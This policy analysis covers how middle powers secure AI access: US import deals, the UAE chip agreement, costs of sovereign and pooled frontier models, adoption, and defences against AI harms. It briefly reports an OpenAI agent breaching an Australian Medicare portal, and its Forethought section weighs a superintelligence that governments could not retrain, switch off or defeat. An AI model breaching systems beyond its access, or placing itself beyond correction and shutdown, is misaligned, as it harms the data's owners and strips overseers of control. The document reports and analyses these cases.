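Governments could lose these assets before realising what they are worth. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht calls for strict screening of foreign investment. He gives the example of Jeff Bezos's company Prometheus, which he says is buying up industrial capacity to redeploy once AI improves. The owners of a robotics firm valued at a few hundred million dollars would gladly sell it for a few billion, but their country might then lose its best bargaining asset. Chatham House regards Google's 2014 purchase of the British AI company DeepMind as such a loss. However, screening requires officials to guess which firms will matter, and owners who cannot sell may struggle to find other investors.

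Leicht adds that keeping a factory in local hands is not enough. Its owners also need to fit it with sensors, train staff to change the production process quickly and share data with the AI developer. Otherwise an American company may find it easier to build a new factory at home.

### Forethought's plan for an American superintelligence

Forethought, a research organisation, considers a more extreme future in which American companies develop superintelligence and the United States might produce 99% of the world's output. Its plan is mainly for democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The plan has two stages, and success at either would be enough. These countries would first preserve as much economic and military strength as possible while AI improves rapidly, then use that strength to ensure that a superintelligence refuses to help Washington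 or Beijing overpower them.

Much of the opening stage resembles Leicht's advice to host data centres, use AI widely so that developers earn a lot from local customers, and support American foreign policy. Forethought adds that governments could buy large shareholdings in AI companies in exchange for access guarantees. It sees some chance that access alone would keep middle powers prosperous. AI creates value only when combined with factories, expertise, suppliers and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If developers compete on price, much of the gain could go to the owners of those assets. Access alone would be less likely to keep middle powers prosperous if AI helped American companies replace the foreign factories quickly.

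The plan's author marks several other steps as remote or doubtful:

- Allies would be ready to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China if Washington refused them access. The author admits that this is far outside what politicians would consider today.
- Allies would obtain "kill switches" that let them destroy American data centres if the United States broke its side of the bargain. The author reserves this for a much later stage, when governments have understood what is at stake.
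- The United States would build a superintelligence that no American government could turn against middle powers, even by retraining it, switching it off or bombing its data centres. The author warns that such a permanent transfer of power to AI might "seem insane to the US".

Verifying that last commitment would be extremely hard. Inspectors would need to know both how a company had trained the model and whether people and other AI systems could still defeat it. The author compares this to predicting the winner of a civil war, and expects any real handover to be gradual, with no clear point of no return.

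Forethought also wants nuclear-armed middle powers to keep the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, as a source of bargaining power. The plan's author concedes that a world with several strong powers could be more prone to war and to reckless competition over AI. A government that wants American companies to trust it with their data centres would also have trouble threatening to supply China or destroy other American data centres. The plan's early steps are useful even if superintelligence never arrives, but the later ones require the US government to accept limits it has shown no sign of wanting.

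### The Emirati agreement

The United Arab Emirates has struck a bargain with Washington. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the two governments announced the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership framework. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), it provides for a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, beginning with one gigawatt. G42, the national AI company, builds the campus, and American companies help to run it. From there they can serve the nearly half of the world's population that lives within 3,200 kilometres.

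The Emiratis conceded a lot in return. Reuters reports that they agreed to cut AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate, a project by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to build data centres in the United States. Middle East AI News' *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans* adds that they must match investment in new data centres in their own region with investment in America. They have also pledged to invest 1.4 trillion dollars in the United States, though that pledge covers the whole relationship, not just access to chips.

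They also accepted American control over how the technology is used. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in remarks carried by Verdict that American companies would operate the data centres and manage the cloud services, with strong guarantees against the diversion of technology. Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, presented the security arrangements as a global benchmark.

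The chips reached the UAE slowly. Sources told Reuters in 2025 that the UAE might import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, but G42's approval that year covered the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* dates confirmation of the first delivery to May 2026, a year after the announcement.

The United Arab Emirates' terms improved greatly in July 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which runs American export controls, moved the country into Country Group A:5, a list of close partners. Emirati government agencies, G42 and its cloud company Core42 can now buy advanced AI chips without a licence. The law firm Baker McKenzie reports that the bureau's reasons included the country's defence partnership with the United States, its export controls and its help during the war with Iran. Access to applications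 has followed. In November the state oil company ADNOC announced a partnership with OpenAI and G42 to plan drilling and sales, according to UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026).

But the privileges of G42 and Core42 are temporary. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* says they expire on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau decides otherwise. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) gives the date as 10 April instead, and quotes a clause under which the companies lose eligibility if they "fail to become U.S. companies". The rule does not define a US company. Becoming one might mean registering in an American state, accepting an American parent or selling a majority of the shares.

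EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export-control specialists had never seen such a clause and did not know how seriously to take it. The US government may want a way out if technology leaks to China, something to trade in later negotiations, or a shareholding in G42. Becoming a US company would damage one of G42's main products, "sovereign AI" data centres for foreign governments, because the CLOUD Act would then apply to its customers' data.

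Abu Dhabi has some means of resisting. Microsoft and the investment firm Silver Lake own shares in G42 and would suffer if it lost its chips, and Emirati funds have invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. These ties come close to the lobbying Leicht hopes data centre deals will create, so the 2027 deadline will be a useful test of that hope. June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026), expects Abu Dhabi to keep its status without restructuring the companies.

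Political favour may also have played a part. An Abu Dhabi investment company bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, for $500 million. Democratic lawmakers have questioned whether this influenced the chip approvals. The purchase alone does not prove that it did, but a future president can more easily reverse a bargain that looks like a favour to a predecessor.

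Chatham House treats the United Arab Emirates as a case of alignment from strength, since it used its money and energy to win large concessions. Leicht, however, told 80,000 Hours that the Emiratis had been in no position to ask for much beyond the chips. Both descriptions fit, since the country obtained computing power that few others could get but has announced no guarantee that Emirati customers will receive new models when Americans do.

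Alignment did not protect the project from the threat of attack either. Reuters reported in September 2026 that officials were planning to spread the campus across the country and perhaps put parts of it underground, after Iran published a video naming it as a potential target.

### Choosing China, or both

Countries can also obtain AI from China. In AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025), Leicht argues that the choice depends on what the United States and China want. If both restrict their best models for military reasons, other countries will have to pick a patron. If both mainly want sales, countries can buy from each, much as India has kept workable relations with Beijing while its economy grew closer to American technology companies. The hardest case is if Washington restricts access and Beijing sells slightly weaker AI cheaply. A government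 would then have to choose between expensive access to frontier AI and a cheaper alternative it might later regret.

By August 2026 the world had moved some way towards that last situation. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) describes widespread use of Chinese open-weight models that perform close to the frontier, and the launch of a China-led World AI Cooperation Organization. Poor countries may find free models attractive, and much of this reliance on China involves no formal alignment.

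China has less to offer a government that wants large data centres, because Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia. Leicht also doubts that Chinese developers will keep giving away their best models once other countries depend on them. He prefers the United States as a partner, but accepts that some middle powers will do well by playing the two against each other.

Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since 2023, and the Saudi AI company Humain buys Nvidia chips under an American licence. But EnterpriseAM notes that Washington can revoke that licence for a particular product or user, while the Emirati companies have a broader status. Park attributes the difference partly to the Emirates' closer defence ties and better-documented export controls, and sees no clear evidence that links to China explain it. Some Emirati state funds still invest in China.

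The Atlas Institute (2025) warns that other countries cannot fully copy Singapore's policy of hosting both American and Chinese companies, because few are as rich, efficient or well placed. Chatham House sees Japan as hedging too, because it combines American chips and cloud services with Japanese-language models for government use. Such hedging requires staff who can make different systems work together, and it may arouse suspicion in both Washington and Beijing.

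### Does alignment lead to subordination?

Critics object that a country that relies on another's AI will eventually have to do as it is told. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* points out that governments can withdraw licences and put pressure on companies. Leicht shares the concern. He told 80,000 Hours that if the gap in power grew wide enough, the United States might want an ally's land for a military base and the ally could do little about it.

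Leicht replies that refusing to align would not make a country independent. Building a rival frontier model would require American chips and probably American coding tools, and Washington could withhold both. A country that imports AI and becomes an important supplier in return at least gives the United States something to lose. Leicht also compares a complete cut-off to a nuclear option, because it would ruin the exporter's reputation and its companies' foreign business for years. Chatham House recommends "informed dependence", in which a government puts the terms in writing, employs people who can evaluate foreign systems and keeps the option of leaving.

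These replies are stronger against a deliberate, total embargo than against smaller restrictions. Leicht argued that the June 2026 export directive, which made two Anthropic models unavailable, had not violated access parity because Americans lost access too. But Brookings explains that the directive barred only foreign nationals, and that Anthropic suspended the models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. With better identity checks, Americans might have kept access while allies lost it.

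Leicht admits that importing AI is a bet. To be certain of access, a country would need its own frontier model, which he thinks is unlikely to happen. He would reconsider if Washington blocked compute-for-access deals or restricted chips even for data centres in allied countries, provided governments were willing to pay for the alternative.

### Small states with little to trade

Most small states cannot follow the Emirati example. Estonia uses roughly eight terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of about 0.9 gigawatts, so a one-gigawatt data centre running at full power would more than double the country's demand. Norway is also small, but it has abundant hydropower and could realistically host one. Papua New Guinea has neither the electricity nor the money. Leicht expects low-income countries to have particularly little influence over the terms on which they get AI.

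They may still benefit from competition between the producer states. The Atlantic Council describes an American export programme that includes financing through the World Bank and other lenders, help for local AI companies, and a technology corps within the Peace Corps to support public services. The Foundation for American Innovation report recommends concentrating such help on treaty allies and strategically important countries in the Global South. Estonia, a NATO member, would qualify. A small neutral country might have to wait, and could receive a Chinese offer first.

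The cheapest parts of Leicht's advice are the most useful for these countries. A health ministry can insist on contracts that let it change models, keep its records in a format that other systems can read, and test an open-weight substitute. Small states can also buy through a larger group, as Estonia could through the European Union, since a developer has more reason to keep a promise to a large market. None of this would stop Washington from restricting a model, so a small state should not launch a service that it cannot run for a few weeks without the model.

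## The case for building national or shared AI

However good its contracts, a country that imports AI leaves someone else to decide whether the service continues. To make that decision itself, its government has to own part of the AI stack, and "sovereign AI" projects differ widely in which part they provide. A government can train its own frontier model, run other developers' models on machines it controls, or adapt an open-weight model to a national language or to the needs of its courts and hospitals.

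Suppose an American supplier withdraws the model that a hospital relies on. A country with a stored open-weight model and its own data centre can switch the hospital over, if someone has prepared for the switch. A country that paid for a model that works very well in Estonian but runs it on an American cloud could lose that model too. Only a country with its own frontier model could replace the service with one just as good, and Woodward and Rogoyski find no state outside the United States and China on a credible path to having such a model.

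### Why governments want each kind

Leicht usually recommends importing AI, but in *The Moonshot* he gives the case for training a frontier model. He wrote the essay just after the June 2026 export directive took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline. He argues that a country would need its own frontier model, however much it cost, if the best systems gave their owners a decisive economic and military advantage and the US government were too erratic for any ally to rely on. Leicht is not convinced that both assumptions hold, but he thinks the evidence for them is growing.

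Governments have reasoned this way about satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Russia and China also have their own systems, and the three together cost tens of billions of dollars. Unlike a navigation satellite, which remains useful for years, a frontier AI model can fall behind within months.

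A ministry that holds a model's weights on its own servers can keep using the model after the developer changes its terms, and its data stays under national law. These benefits don't depend on how good the best AI becomes. Chatham House considers relying on foreign open models significantly better than relying on foreign proprietary ones for countries that want AI to serve the public interest.

Adapting a model makes sense where commercial developers see too small a market. Switzerland trained a model called Apertus from scratch, and it performs far worse than the most advanced models. The canton of Ticino then fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents, which meant training it further on examples of that task. CNAS reports that the fine-tuned model translates them better than Llama Scout, a model from the American company Meta. This is only one task, but a public office needs it done,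 and the documents can stay in Switzerland.

### What it costs to keep up with the frontier

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. They spread the price of the chips over their useful life and charged each model for its share. A more recent figure, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), puts the growth in training costs at 3.5 times a year. If a training run costs C today and costs grow by a factor g each year, a run at the frontier in t years will cost:

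```
C × g^t

$1 billion × 2.4^3 = about $14 billion
$1 billion × 3.5^3 = about $43 billion
```

A small difference in the growth rate therefore triples the bill after three years. The record since 2023 suggests that costs have grown more slowly than either rate. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive known run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. That is about a doubling each year, which would turn $1 billion into $8 billion in three years. Developers publish little about their costs, so the most expensive recent runs may be missing from the data. Even at the slowest rate, a government that set a fixed budget for a four-year programme would probably find it far too small before the end.

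The final training run is also only a small part of the expense, because developers spend much more on experiments, generating training data and models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and that final runs accounted for 9.6% of it. The shares at two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. At these rates, a developer whose final run costs $1 billion would spend roughly $4 billion to $10 billion on research computing in total.

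A latecomer might need fewer experiments because it can copy what worked for others. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

Most governments are far from matching what leading AI companies spend. CNAS finds that outside the ten biggest spenders, governments' disclosed investment in sovereign AI rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. At the 2026 rate, $300 million would cover about three days of that spending.

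### Leicht's $500 billion project

No middle power could pay these costs alone, so several writers propose sharing them. Leicht's proposal is the most ambitious. Several democracies would jointly own a company that would build a frontier model within about two years of its launch. The EU, Canada and Australia would be the first members, and Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later. The company's founders would be leading researchers with wide powers, and each government would appoint a senior official to deal with them. A member that pulled out early would lose its stake.

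The company would buy the useful parts of existing developers, such as France's Mistral and the Canadian-German pairing of Cohere and Aleph Alpha, without keeping their structures. Leicht thinks top researchers would not join a continuation of companies they consider failures. He estimates the cost over four years as follows.

| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, in data centres drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts | 275–300 |
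| Keeping public support, for example through electricity subsidies and payments to host regions | 80 |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up by leaving American companies | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting compute and taking over public supercomputers until the new data centres open | 25 |
| Energy, power generation and grid improvements | 13 |
| American coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |

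The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht describes the chip and data centre figures as guesses that should be within the right order of magnitude, but they may well be too low. He assumes the project needs somewhat less compute than an American developer because it would have few customers at first, yet a developer without customers would still have to pay for most of the compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that serving paying customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute spending in the first half of 2026. At least $5.9 billion went on training, research and the company's own use of its models.

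Leading AI companies would also keep advancing during the four years. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. If that figure tripled again in 2027, OpenAI's spending in that year alone would equal half of Leicht's chip budget. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that he expects the project's price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay.

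He also told Reed that the allied democracies could afford $500 billion on paper, but that no treasury would probably be happy to pay its share. The project would have no proven customers, and the United States could obstruct it from the start by withholding chips and coding agents. To counter this, Leicht proposes that members threaten to stop supplying the equipment and materials that American chip companies need, which would use up much of their bargaining power on this one project.

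Leicht accepts that some readers will take his plan as proof that frontier sovereignty is hopeless. guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, praises the essay but warns that it could be used to justify doing nothing. That would be a mistake, because the plan's cost is no reason to reject cheaper projects with other aims.

### Other ways to pool resources

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site that does not represent the organisation's views, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Training costs the same however many people use the model, so countries save most by sharing that cost. Each could then run the finished model in its own data centres under its own law. The article cites the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as evidence that European countries can manage shared projects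 of this size.

The article also describes how countries could train a model together without handing over sensitive data. France's national supercomputing agency and the University of Bristol are working on federated learning, in which each country's computers train on local data and share only what the model learns. This would suit health ministries that cannot legally send patient records abroad. According to the article, such work could eventually support a frontier model, so it is early evidence at best.

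The article is more optimistic about resources than its evidence justifies. It says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who left for California years ago and may not want to return. The longer paper behind the article, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), puts the combined compute of the other six G7 countries at only about 7% of the American total. The estimate that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars also appears to leave out most of the experiments before the final run.

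*Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, proposes that the EU form a club with countries such as Britain, Canada, India and Japan. Members would fund joint research into new approaches to AI, especially for robots, in the hope of a breakthrough that makes the frontier cheaper to reach. They would share their data centres, so that a Canadian company could use European chips in return for money and European access to Canadian chips. They could also offer poorer countries an alternative to American and Chinese systems. Leicht thinks a bet on new approaches is worth making but unlikely to succeed, since a rich American developer would probably find any such breakthrough first.

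Brookings suggests that Europe, Japan and South Korea concentrate on AI that operates power grids, railways, ports and hospital systems, rather than aim for the general-purpose frontier. Regulators in these areas may refuse a Chinese system whatever its price. Under the plan, called "modular sovereignty", the partners would pool large training runs, computing power, testing and some data, while each country kept control of the applications built on top. Governments would promise to buy from one another's companies, which would give those companies reliable customers and data from real use.

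This plan relies on industries the members already have, so it is more credible than building a new rival to OpenAI. But Brookings estimates that it would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national funds could plausibly supply only tens of billions. Joint EU borrowing could raise more, but many of the necessary budget changes need every member state's agreement.

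### What governments have built so far

CNAS's Sovereign AI Index is the fullest record of these efforts. The first edition, in April 2026, found that about 70% of projects had at least one foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those involved an American company. In the August update, which covers 184 projects, the share with a foreign partner had fallen to about 63%. American companies were still involved in four-fifths of those, or about half of all projects.

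The fall could mean that governments are becoming more independent, but CNAS can count only the partners that projects disclose. The count also misses some dependence. For example, CNAS lists only Korean partners for A.X K1, a model that a group of companies led by SK Telecom trained on Nvidia chips. Nvidia supplies the processors for 45% of the infrastructure projects in the index. CNAS concludes that governments that build data centres to escape American cloud companies mostly replace one dependence on the United States with another.

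A.X K1 is still an impressive result for the money. It has 519 billion parameters, and anyone can download and modify it. SK Telecom trained it for about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 chips. At the rental prices Denain and Wu assume for a similar chip, renting the chips would cost between $3 million and $8 million, not counting experiments, staff or later training. The South Korean government supports several competing groups instead of choosing one national champion. Brookings reports that four Korean models from the first half of 2026 made Epoch AI's list of notable models, although none matches the best American and Chinese systems.

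Japan is putting more emphasis on AI for machines. Its Noetra project, which has investment from 44 companies and organisations, is developing models for robots, factories and logistics using data that Japanese manufacturers already hold. Its planned computing cluster will need about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the US government could still obstruct it by restricting exports.

India has 11 projects in the CNAS index, more than any other country. One of them produced Sarvam, a family of models trained on Indian languages, which health and education services already use. Woodward and Rogoyski describe India's aim as building AI that is useful locally rather than matching the frontier. Even so, one of its new supercomputers has Emirati funding and uses American chips.

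The EU is concentrating on computing power. On 30 July 2026 it invited companies to bid to build up to seven "gigafactories", or very large AI data centres. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives minimum sizes of 75,000 AI chips at each of four sites and 100,000 at each of the other three. The German broadcaster DW reports a funding target of €30 billion (about $34 billion), with €10 billion from the EU and its members and the rest from private investors.

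The seven sites together would have at least 600,000 chips, a fifth of what Leicht thinks a frontier project needs. A single American data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, already has about 550,000, by Woodward and Rogoyski's figures. The whole €30 billion is less than the $38 billion up-front cost Epoch AI gives for a typical one-gigawatt data centre.

Most of that money is also uncertain. Open Future reports that the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, which member states are expected to match, and that any further EU money depends on the bloc's next long-term budget. In November the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU, extended the timetable, and its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now lists deadlines in December 2026 and February 2027. The gigafactories could give European researchers and companies much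 better access to computing power, but they are not a plan for a frontier model, because nobody has decided which developer would get enough of the chips to train one.

Britain's ambitions also fall short of the frontier, though its official documents do not promise to match it. It has committed £2 billion to expanding public compute twentyfold by 2030, and a group of British companies is training a national open-weight model on the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

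Elsewhere, many plans have made little progress. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* finds that many lack clear funding and technical expertise. 40% of the countries in the CNAS index have only one project.

### What a country without a frontier model can buy

Woodward and Rogoyski list the kinds of control that a state with little or no AI industry could achieve. The costs are their own order-of-magnitude estimates.

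| Kind of control | What the government pays for | Likely cost | Problem it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Domestic machines that run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign supplier withdraws its model |
| Data and governance | Laws and staff to control data and audit AI systems in use | Modest | Foreign companies or governments can see sensitive data |
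| National models | Fine-tuning open-weight models for local languages and priority services | Under $10 million per model | Commercial developers ignore local needs |
| Evaluation and talent | Independent testing, and training people to run and adapt AI | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Officials cannot judge or use the AI they obtain |

Woodward and Rogoyski expect the whole set to cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas training frontier models would cost billions, and more each year. A small state could start with a fine-tuned model and a few testers, then share machines with its neighbours. Papua New Guinea and Nepal both entered the CNAS index in 2026, so interest extends beyond rich countries.

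A government that plans to run an open-weight model also needs enough chips to serve its users. The developer of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, recommends running it on at least 64 connected AI chips. Woodward and Rogoyski put a cluster of 100,000 chips at $3 billion to $5 billion, and at that price per chip, 64 would cost $2 million to $3 million. Almost any government could afford that, but 64 chips can handle only so many requests at once. A health service that wanted every hospital to switch to the model on the same morning would need many more, and most would sit idle until then unless other public bodies used them.

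Governments also need their own copies of the weights. In July 2026, American technology companies and start-ups lobbied against restrictions that the United States was reportedly considering on Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a country should keep lawful copies on its own machines, because a government can close a download site or hosting service as easily as it can block a proprietary model.

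National models fine-tuned from an existing model depend on that model's developer. Of the 25 projects in CNAS's data with a disclosed base model, 14 used Meta's Llama. Projects in five countries, including Egypt and Singapore, now use Alibaba's Qwen.

### Is self-reliance an illusion?

In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) calls total AI self-reliance "an illusion" and argues that pursuing it can make countries less secure. Liu gives the example of Japan's 2019 restrictions on exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea, which led South Korea to develop its own suppliers and split a regional supply chain. Liu prefers small groups in which each country supplies something the others need.

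The charge is correct about the whole AI stack, which not even the United States controls. But the Korean example also supports limited self-reliance. South Korea found a domestic replacement for one product that a neighbour had used against it, rather than trying to make everything itself. That is much closer to storing an open-weight model than to spending $500 billion on a rival to OpenAI.

A fallback also becomes cheaper over time. Better training methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, according to research that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. In three years, training a model that costs $1 billion today would take about one twenty-third of the compute, which would cost roughly $44 million at today's chip prices. By then, a new frontier run might cost between $14 billion and $43 billion. A government that can accept being three years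 behind would therefore pay far less than one that cannot, provided that both trends continue and the country has people who know the better methods.

Leicht objects to a national developer that aims to stay just behind the leaders. Leicht argues that importing models is cheaper as long as Washington keeps selling them, and that second-best models would not protect anyone if Washington withheld decisive ones. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues instead that middle powers should jointly fund an open model one or two steps behind the frontier, to keep the market competitive so that no supplier could dictate terms.

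Leicht's dilemma leaves out temporary interruptions. After the directive of 12 June 2026, foreign users had no access to Fable 5 until 1 July. During those 19 days, a bank or hospital running a weaker model on its own machines could have continued much of its work. But this fallback does not need a national developer, and Leicht himself recommends keeping some capacity at home.

The fallback is weakest in cyber defence. Sorting security logs, reviewing code and deciding which software to patch first do not require the best model, but attackers may have a better one than the defenders. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore call a trailing capability "a floor, not parity". How long a country could manage with one depends on how much worse open-weight models are in practice.

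A shared open model would be most valuable if American and Chinese companies stopped publishing theirs. Existing copies would then become outdated, and most countries could not train a replacement. South Korea's experience suggests that a group of middle powers could train one without Leicht's budget, as long as they did not try to match the most advanced models.

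## The case for fast adoption and stronger domestic defences

Patients gain nothing from a health service's AI until doctors use it, no matter how the service obtained the model. Meanwhile, criminals can use their own models to attack hospitals. This suggests that a government without a frontier model should prioritise putting AI to good use quickly and limiting the harm that anyone's AI can do within its borders.

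### The race to use AI

In *The Race Worth Winning*, a paper for the Foundation for American Innovation, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers cannot win the race to build frontier AI but could lead in adapting it to their governments and economies. Middle powers have working bureaucracies and industries for AI to transform, which the least developed countries often lack.

Leicht and Ball do not say how to reform public bodies to use AI well. They also do not resolve the problems of access, bottlenecks and lost tax revenue that Leicht raises elsewhere. Access is the most important of these problems because the more a country relies on AI, the more it loses if its access is cut off.

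RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* argues that models "simply near the front of the pack" are good enough for most work in factories, hospitals and shipping once organisations build them into their routines. The exceptions may include military systems that have to be milliseconds faster than an enemy's. If RUSI is right, a hospital that lost access to the best model could keep most of the benefit by using a slightly weaker one.

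HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) reports early results from Britain's health service, where AI helps clinicians analyse over 210,000 chest X-rays a month, about a third of the service's total. Clinicians identified 11.5% more suspected lung cancers within 24 hours, or about 400 more patients a month, and the average wait for a follow-up CT scan fell from 6.3 to 5.6 days. However, the Treasury was promoting its own spending and does not explain how it ruled out other causes.

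The Treasury also credits the tax authority's digital assistant with 6.3 million customer interactions and "around 400 full-time equivalent work hours" saved. Taken literally, that is a saving of about a quarter of a second per interaction. If the Treasury meant the work of 400 full-time staff, the saving is about six minutes. Governments will need better measurements to know whether adoption is worthwhile.

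### Limiting harm after a model's release

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from a new AI capability to its effects on society into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Suppose a company develops a model that writes convincing emails, and the model becomes widely available. A criminal uses it to trick an arms manufacturer's staff and gets into the manufacturer's files, which is the initial harm. The impact comes when the criminal sells weapon designs from those files to a hostile state.

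Only the developer and its government can do much about development and diffusion. Everything a society does about the later steps is what Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation, and they distinguish three kinds:

- Avoidance makes harmful use harder or more costly. The manufacturer could keep its staff's contact details private.
- Defence makes harmful use less likely to succeed. The company could train staff to spot fake emails and let very few of them open sensitive files.
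- Remedy limits the consequences of an initial harm. The company could plant false documents among the real ones, so that the buyer cannot trust the designs.

Bernardi and colleagues expect restrictions on models to become less effective over time. As training methods improve, more developers can afford to build a model of any given ability, and users can cheaply remove the safeguards from open-weight models. The argument is particularly relevant to dependent states, which have no authority to impose such restrictions anyway. But it does not show that any particular measure works, and Bernardi and colleagues make no claims about the merits of the measures they give as examples.

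### Seven measures

The table places seven common measures on this path.

| Measure | What people do | Step it interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Patching and basic cyber hygiene | Install software fixes quickly, require a second login check and disconnect systems that need not be online | Use to initial harm: the attack fails |
| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | Suppliers check the sequence and the customer before making DNA | Use to initial harm: a person with AI-written instructions cannot get the material |
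| Medical stockpiles | Hospitals store protective equipment and drugs | Initial harm to impact: fewer infections and deaths follow a release |
| Incident reporting | Organisations tell a public authority about attacks and near misses | Use to initial harm, for the next target, which can fix the same weakness |
| Manual fallbacks | Staff practise running a service without AI | Initial harm to impact: the service continues |
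| Emergency powers | Officials isolate networks, cut power or buy equipment without delay | Initial harm to impact: the damage stops spreading |
| Staff able to evaluate models | Testers look for faults and dangerous abilities | Before use, if a ministry rejects a faulty model; they also show which other defences are urgent |

Patching is the most widely useful of these. The British security minister Dan Jarvis said in April that companies are most at risk because they have not updated their systems or adopted basic protections, according to Computer Weekly's *UK to build 'national cyber shield' to protect against AI cyber threats*. But organisations can't patch a flaw until someone has found it and written a fix. Until then, they have to rely on backups and on keeping vulnerable systems offline.

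DNA screening works best when many countries require it, because an attacker can order from a country that doesn't. A small state that makes no synthetic DNA can tell its laboratories to buy only from suppliers that screen, though this would not stop an attacker abroad from starting a pandemic. Stockpiles help wherever the outbreak begins. Masks are useful against almost any airborne disease, but a stored vaccine may not work against an altered pathogen.

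An Australian case shows the value of incident reporting. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the federal government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct consequences minor, but a prompt report would have given other agencies three more months to look for the same weakness.

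In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the American research institute RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that some AI accidents are inevitable because agents act very fast inside systems whose parts interact in ways nobody fully understands. Jackson recommends that power, water and communications companies keep manual or older controls they can return to, but accepts that maintaining these alongside automation costs money.

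Jackson also asks whether officials would have the power to stop a harmful agent. Firefighters can cut the electricity to a burning building, but they may have no clear authority to cut off a data centre that they suspect of running the agent. The data centre's operator may be unable to tell which customer is responsible, and disconnecting the whole building could also take down hospital systems. Jackson therefore wants data centres to develop ways to shut down a single customer's system. If the agent runs in another country, a government can do little beyond blocking its traffic at home.

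### Do defenders need frontier AI?

The heads of the cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (22 June 2026) that frontier AI would transform attack and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months." They told organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, patch faster, deal with unsupported software, restrict who can log in, and rehearse their response to a breach.

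CNA's *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns* notes that most of this was standard advice. The deadlines have changed more than the advice. In the same month, the American cyber defence agency gave federal officials three days to deal with serious flaws.

New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre has told government bodies that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected". Its *Cyber readiness in the Frontier AI era* (2026), adapted from an Australian advisory, directs them to existing rules, including ten minimum standards on matters such as patching, data recovery and incident planning. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that the Australian government expects AI to shorten attacks from days to hours.

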